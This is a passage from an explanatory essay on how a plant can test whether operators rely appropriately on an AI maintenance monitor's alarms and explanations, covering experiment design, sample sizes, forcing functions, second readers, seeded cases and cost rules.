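Afroogh and colleagues would have experts verify a system's predictions against real outcomes instead of trying to explain them. This is the right way to find out how much to trust a monitor in general, but it helps less when an operator has to judge a single alarm and won't know the outcome for days. An explanation can still be useful then if it directs the operator to something they can check.

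For the pump, the screen could show bearing temperature and cooling flow trends side by side, above the ranking. The operator would see both within a few seconds, without having to doubt the ranking first. They might still ignore the flow because it is only one standard deviation below its expected value, and on most nights ignoring it would be correct.

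## How can a plant test its review before relying on it?

A plant can give its reviewers alarms with known causes and count how often they decide correctly with and without the explanation. Researchers have tested automated diagnosis in simulated control rooms since at least 2008, and a plant can use much of their method.

### Building the test

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an alarm went off and an automated aid named the cause. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and history graphs, and two to four readings were enough for most faults. Each reading appeared only after a click, so the researchers could see what participants checked. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute,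 because a real operator would have other work too.

In two earlier studies of this kind, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them hadn't checked it properly. A plant should therefore record which trends reviewers open as well as what they decide.

The plant can run the test on its training simulator or on replayed plant data. On the simulator, reviewers can slow a pump and see what happens, and the instructor knows the cause of the fault because they created it. Replayed data includes the noise of the real plant but can't respond to reviewers' actions. It is also useful only if someone confirmed the cause at the time, which rules out many work orders.

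The cases should combine real and false alarms with right and wrong explanations, where "right" means correct about the machine.

| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarm (blocked cooling line) | Points to low cooling flow | Points to the bearing |
| False alarm (thermometer reads too high) | Points to the thermometer | Points to the bearing |

If wrong explanations appeared only with false alarms, reviewers could learn to use one to spot the other. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) suggests that future research compare bad explanations of correct answers with good explanations of incorrect ones. There is some evidence that people handle the first combination badly. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes research in which most people who saw a correct decision with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the decision. In a plant,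 such a reviewer would correctly accept the alarm but order the wrong part because of the flawed explanation.

Each combination needs easy and hard cases, since difficulty can change how much people rely on advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that studies often omit difficulty. Wrong explanations should preferably be real outputs from the monitor, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

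Reviewers then judge the cases in three arms. In the first, they see only the raw signals and decide whether there is a fault. The second arm adds the alarm score, and the third adds the explanation. Comparing the second and third arms isolates the effect of the explanation. The signals-only arm shows whether reviewers would have done better without the monitor's advice.

The plant should count correct acceptances of real alarms separately from correct overrides of false ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations improved the first but not the second, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown. The plant should also count how many faults reviewers locate, time each decision, and ask reviewers how sure they are, to detect false confidence. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people also reported which information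 they based each decision on. A plant could ask its reviewers the same question and compare their answers with its record of the trends they opened.

### How many cases, and how many people?

If reviewers make no mistakes in 60 independent cases, their true failure rate could still be about 5%. The 95% upper bound is the rate $p$ at which 60 correct decisions in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

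$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\% .$$

One mistake in 60 cases raises the upper bound to about 7.7%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 cases without a mistake. The 60 cases also have to be the kind the plant is worried about. If the plant divides them equally among the four combinations in the table, each combination gets only 15, and making no mistakes on 15 cases gives an upper bound of 18%.

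The calculation doesn't work if one person judges all 60 cases. Suppose one reviewer in ten believes every convincing but wrong explanation and the other nine never do. The average failure rate is 10%, but a test of one randomly chosen reviewer has a 90% chance of finding no mistakes, however many cases it includes. A test of 60 reviewers with one case each has only a 0.2% chance of finding none.

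Most tests fall between these extremes. A common approximation for the number of independent judgements is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the total number of judgements, $k$ is the number per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. If $\rho$ is 0.2, 60 judgements by 12 people are worth about 33 independent ones, and 60 by one person are worth fewer than 5. Cases have the same problem, since 60 people who judge the same false alarm reveal little about any other.

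A plant with 12 reviewers could prepare 48 cases, 12 for each combination, and split both the reviewers and the cases into three groups. In each arm, each group of reviewers would see a different third of the cases, so every reviewer would judge every case once, and four reviewers would judge each case in each arm. At ten minutes a case, this would take each reviewer eight hours, or 96 hours in total. A test of this size is enough to find a large effect but could easily miss a small one.

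Testing is worthwhile because the share of false alarms that reviewers override can greatly change how many hours a plant wastes. Suppose a plant has 60 false alarms a year, and each one that reviewers don't override leads to 10 hours of unnecessary work. If reviewers override 97% of them, as the Siemens workers with heatmaps did with wrong predictions, an average of 1.8 remain and the plant wastes 18 hours a year. If they override 51%, as the radiologists with heatmaps did, 29.4 remain and the plant wastes 294 hours.

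### Making people think before they accept advice

If the test shows that reviewers accept too many wrong alarms, the plant can add cognitive forcing functions, which make advice harder to accept automatically. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to request them, wait 30 seconds or make their own choice first.

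The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. When it did, people followed it in 64% of cases if they saw the suggestion immediately and in 48% with a forcing measure. Forcing raised the share who chose the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions. Forcing therefore undid less than half of the harm from the wrong advice.

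Participants also found the system more complex with forcing, rating its complexity 2.95 out of 5 instead of 2.64. Overall, they did about equally well with and without forcing (57% and 56%), so they probably gave fewer correct answers with it when the AI was right. None of the three measures was clearly better than the others.

The benefit may not extend to professional decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing measures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. A plant should test any such measure on its own reviewers before adopting it.

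### Recording a judgement first

Reviewers may be less swayed by a model's errors if they give their own judgement before seeing its output. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged criminal cases from witness statements. When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing its assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

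But the people who judged first hadn't yet seen the wrong advice, and most of the benefit had disappeared by their final decision. After seeing the advice, only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group, who had the advice on the screen. That difference could be due to chance.

Professionals may be more reluctant to change their minds. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eight of them recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's. After seeing it, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's.

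When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's output reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw the output immediately. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, those who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) but less often when it was right (94% compared with 96%). Judging first made them more independent without clearly making them more accurate. Judging first took no measurable extra time, but reviewing times varied so much that the study could have missed a difference. The radiologists who judged first also rated the AI less useful.

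The reviewer's first judgement is probably most useful as a record. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) scores each decision using the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer. This distinguishes a reviewer who gave up a correct answer because of the advice from one who was wrong from the start. A plant could also send a case to a second reader whenever the first judgement differs from the monitor's output, so that the reviewer doesn't have to resolve the conflict alone.

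### Checking a signal and considering another cause

A plant could also require reviewers to check a diagnosis against a raw signal before accepting it. In earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues describe, only a minority of the people who made all the necessary checks still followed a wrong diagnosis. But people who check voluntarily may be more careful in general, so requiring everyone to check may help less than these results suggest.

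Reviewers can also look at the evidence and still miss a problem. Manzey and colleagues found signs that some people open a contradictory reading without taking it in. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 42 students inspected pictures of circuit boards. Half of them worked after a robot that had already marked nearly all the defects. Both groups looked at almost all of each board, but those who followed the robot found on average 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while those working alone found 4.2.

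The check should therefore require an answer, not just a click. For the pump, the reviewer could enter the cooling flow and state whether it fits a worn bearing. This might take less than a minute if the trend is on the screen, but much longer if someone has to go to the machine. A plant should probably reserve the slower checks for expensive repairs. If every alarm requires a slow check, people may start entering "fits" without looking.

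Training can support these checks, but it should include wrong diagnoses as well as missed alarms. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), some of the 24 participants experienced missed alarms in training. They relied less on the alarm afterwards but were no less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. A plant can't rely on experience alone, since the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in experts as well as beginners.

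The screen can also show alternative causes. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the forcing measures from medicine and aviation include a version of this, which requires doctors to have an alternative hypothesis before they accept a diagnosis. There is little direct evidence that showing alternative causes would help with alarms, but *AI Knows Best?* describes research in which people questioned an AI's decision more when its visual and written explanations conflicted.

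An alternative cause is most useful if it comes with a way to tell it apart from the first. For example, an explanation could name a worn bearing and a blocked cooling line, and suggest checking the flow to distinguish them. A list of ten possible causes mainly gives the reviewer more to read. The plant could find candidate causes by comparing several attributions, as in the combined rankings for manipulated signals. But if the real cause isn't listed, an explanation with two wrong causes may look more thorough than an explanation with one.

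### Admitting that the fault can't be located

A monitor can also raise an alarm without naming a location. Suppose its explanation gives the right location for 60 of 100 real alarms, and the software withholds the location for the 30 alarms where its confidence is lowest. If 20 of those 30 locations would have been wrong, the number of wrong locations falls from 40 to 20. The plant also loses 10 correct locations, and reviewers have to search without help in 30 cases.

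That may be a good trade, because missing advice seems to do less harm than wrong advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* describes a process-control simulation in which an aid worked perfectly for several trials and then either became unavailable or gave a wrong answer. Accuracy fell much more when the aid was wrong than when it was unavailable.

Withholding some advice can also change how often people accept the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with AI advice. For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the decisions. Self-rated experts in this group accepted later advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% when the AI always advised, and found the task less demanding. Among everyone else, acceptance was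 68.1% when the AI withheld some advice and 73.4% when it always advised, a difference that could be due to chance.

Experienced operators may, like the self-rated experts, become more willing to accept the locations that remain. Accepting more of the advice was an improvement in the experiment because all of it was correct. In a plant, the same willingness could also make operators more likely to accept a wrong location that the software gave with high confidence. The plant could check for this by including some alarms with no location in the three-arm test.

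### What a second reader adds

Adding a second reader costs the most, and the evidence for it is fairly good. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search simulated mammograms for rare targets, either alone or in pairs, one after the other. In the last part of one experiment, pairs found an average of 6.1 of nine targets, compared with 3.2 for people working alone. Pairs spent about twice as long on each image (16.0 seconds compared with 7.6) and made more false alarms over the whole experiment (4.3 compared with 1.6).

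The pairs' results were similar whether or not the second person could see the first person's marks. But Cymek also describes a simulated chemical plant where people had other tasks at the same time. There, second inspectors checked much less when they could see a reliable colleague's verdicts, but not when the verdicts were hidden. Control-room staff are usually busy with other tasks, so it is safer to hide the first reader's verdict until the second has recorded their own.

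### Testing after the monitor is in use

Reviewers may behave differently once the test is over, so a plant should keep giving them cases with known answers. Airports already do this with X-ray software that occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener finds it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners. The scores predicted how well screeners did when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them, which is good evidence that cases with known answers measure a useful skill.

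Each screener needed about 100 seeded cases for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Few plants could collect that many. If an operator reviews 200 alarms a year and about 3% are seeded, close to the rate at the airport, 100 cases would take 17 years. The researchers found that a standard formula predicts the reliability of a different number of cases well:

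$$r_2 = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1} .$$

Here $r_1$ is the known reliability and $k$ is the new number of cases divided by the old number. With 25 cases, $k$ is 0.25 and the reliability falls to about 0.37. A plant should therefore pool the results to judge the display and the procedure, and not use them to rank or punish individuals.

Seeding is also riskier in a plant than at an airport, because an operator might shut down a healthy pump. Seeded alarms should appear only in the monitor's display and never reach the controls or the protection system. Operators should know that seeding happens, and the software should tell them a case was seeded as soon as they record a verdict, before anyone touches the equipment. The software should also stop seeding during a real disturbance. Cases that would require an operator to act within seconds should be run on the simulator instead.

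The airport's seeded cases all contain a threat, so they don't measure how often screeners suspect harmless bags. A plant needs seeded false alarms too, including some with convincing wrong explanations. It still needs to inspect a random sample of dismissed alarms to see how reviewers handled alarms that weren't seeded. The plant should repeat the full test when it retrains the monitor, changes important sensors or replaces the language model that writes the explanations.

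### When to remove an explanation

The plant also has to decide what its mistakes cost. Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025) offer a starting point in *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*. If preventive maintenance costs $m$ and a failure costs $f$, acting on every alarm saves money when

$$\frac{m}{f} < \frac{TP}{TP + \lambda\,FP},$$

where $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of real and false alarms, and $\lambda$ is the cost of responding to a false alarm as a share of the cost of maintenance. With 40 real alarms and 60 false ones, maintenance has to cost less than 40% of a failure if every alarm leads to a full repair. If an inspection reveals the false alarms for a quarter of the cost, the limit rises to 73%.

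Hughes and colleagues assume that an explanation makes maintenance cheaper. In the first case, an explanation that cuts maintenance costs by 20% would raise the limit from 40% to 50%. But a wrong explanation can make maintenance more expensive. The three-arm test can replace this assumption with measurements. Suppose its results, applied to the same 100 alarms, are as follows.

| | Score alone | Score and explanation |
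|---|---|---|
| Real alarms dismissed | 4 | 2 |
| False alarms accepted | 18 | 24 |
| Real alarms accepted, but wrong part replaced | 10 | 16 |

If a plant loses 10 hours to each unnecessary intervention, 20 to each wrong part and $F$ to each missed fault, it loses a total of $4F + 380$ hours with the score alone and $2F + 560$ with the explanation. The explanation is worth keeping if the plant loses more than 90 hours to each missed fault.

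This assumes the crew finds the real fault in time after replacing the wrong part. If the machine breaks down instead, each wrong part costs another $F$, and the totals become $14F + 380$ and $18F + 560$. The explanation is then worse whatever a missed fault costs. A test that counted only accepted and rejected alarms would not have shown this, because the explanation did help reviewers recognise real faults.

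The plant should set its rule for removing an explanation before it sees the results. A reasonable rule is to remove the explanation if the total cost is higher than when reviewers see only the score, and to suspend it if reviewers start following wrong explanations in seeded cases much more often than they did in the test. If the explanation only makes reviewers accept more alarms of every kind, telling them to inspect more alarms may have the same effect more cheaply.

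If an explanation helps people with faulty sensors but misleads them about blocked pipes, the plant can switch it off just for blocked pipes. On the pump, the plant would hide the ranking but keep the alarm, the bearing temperature and the cooling flow on the screen.
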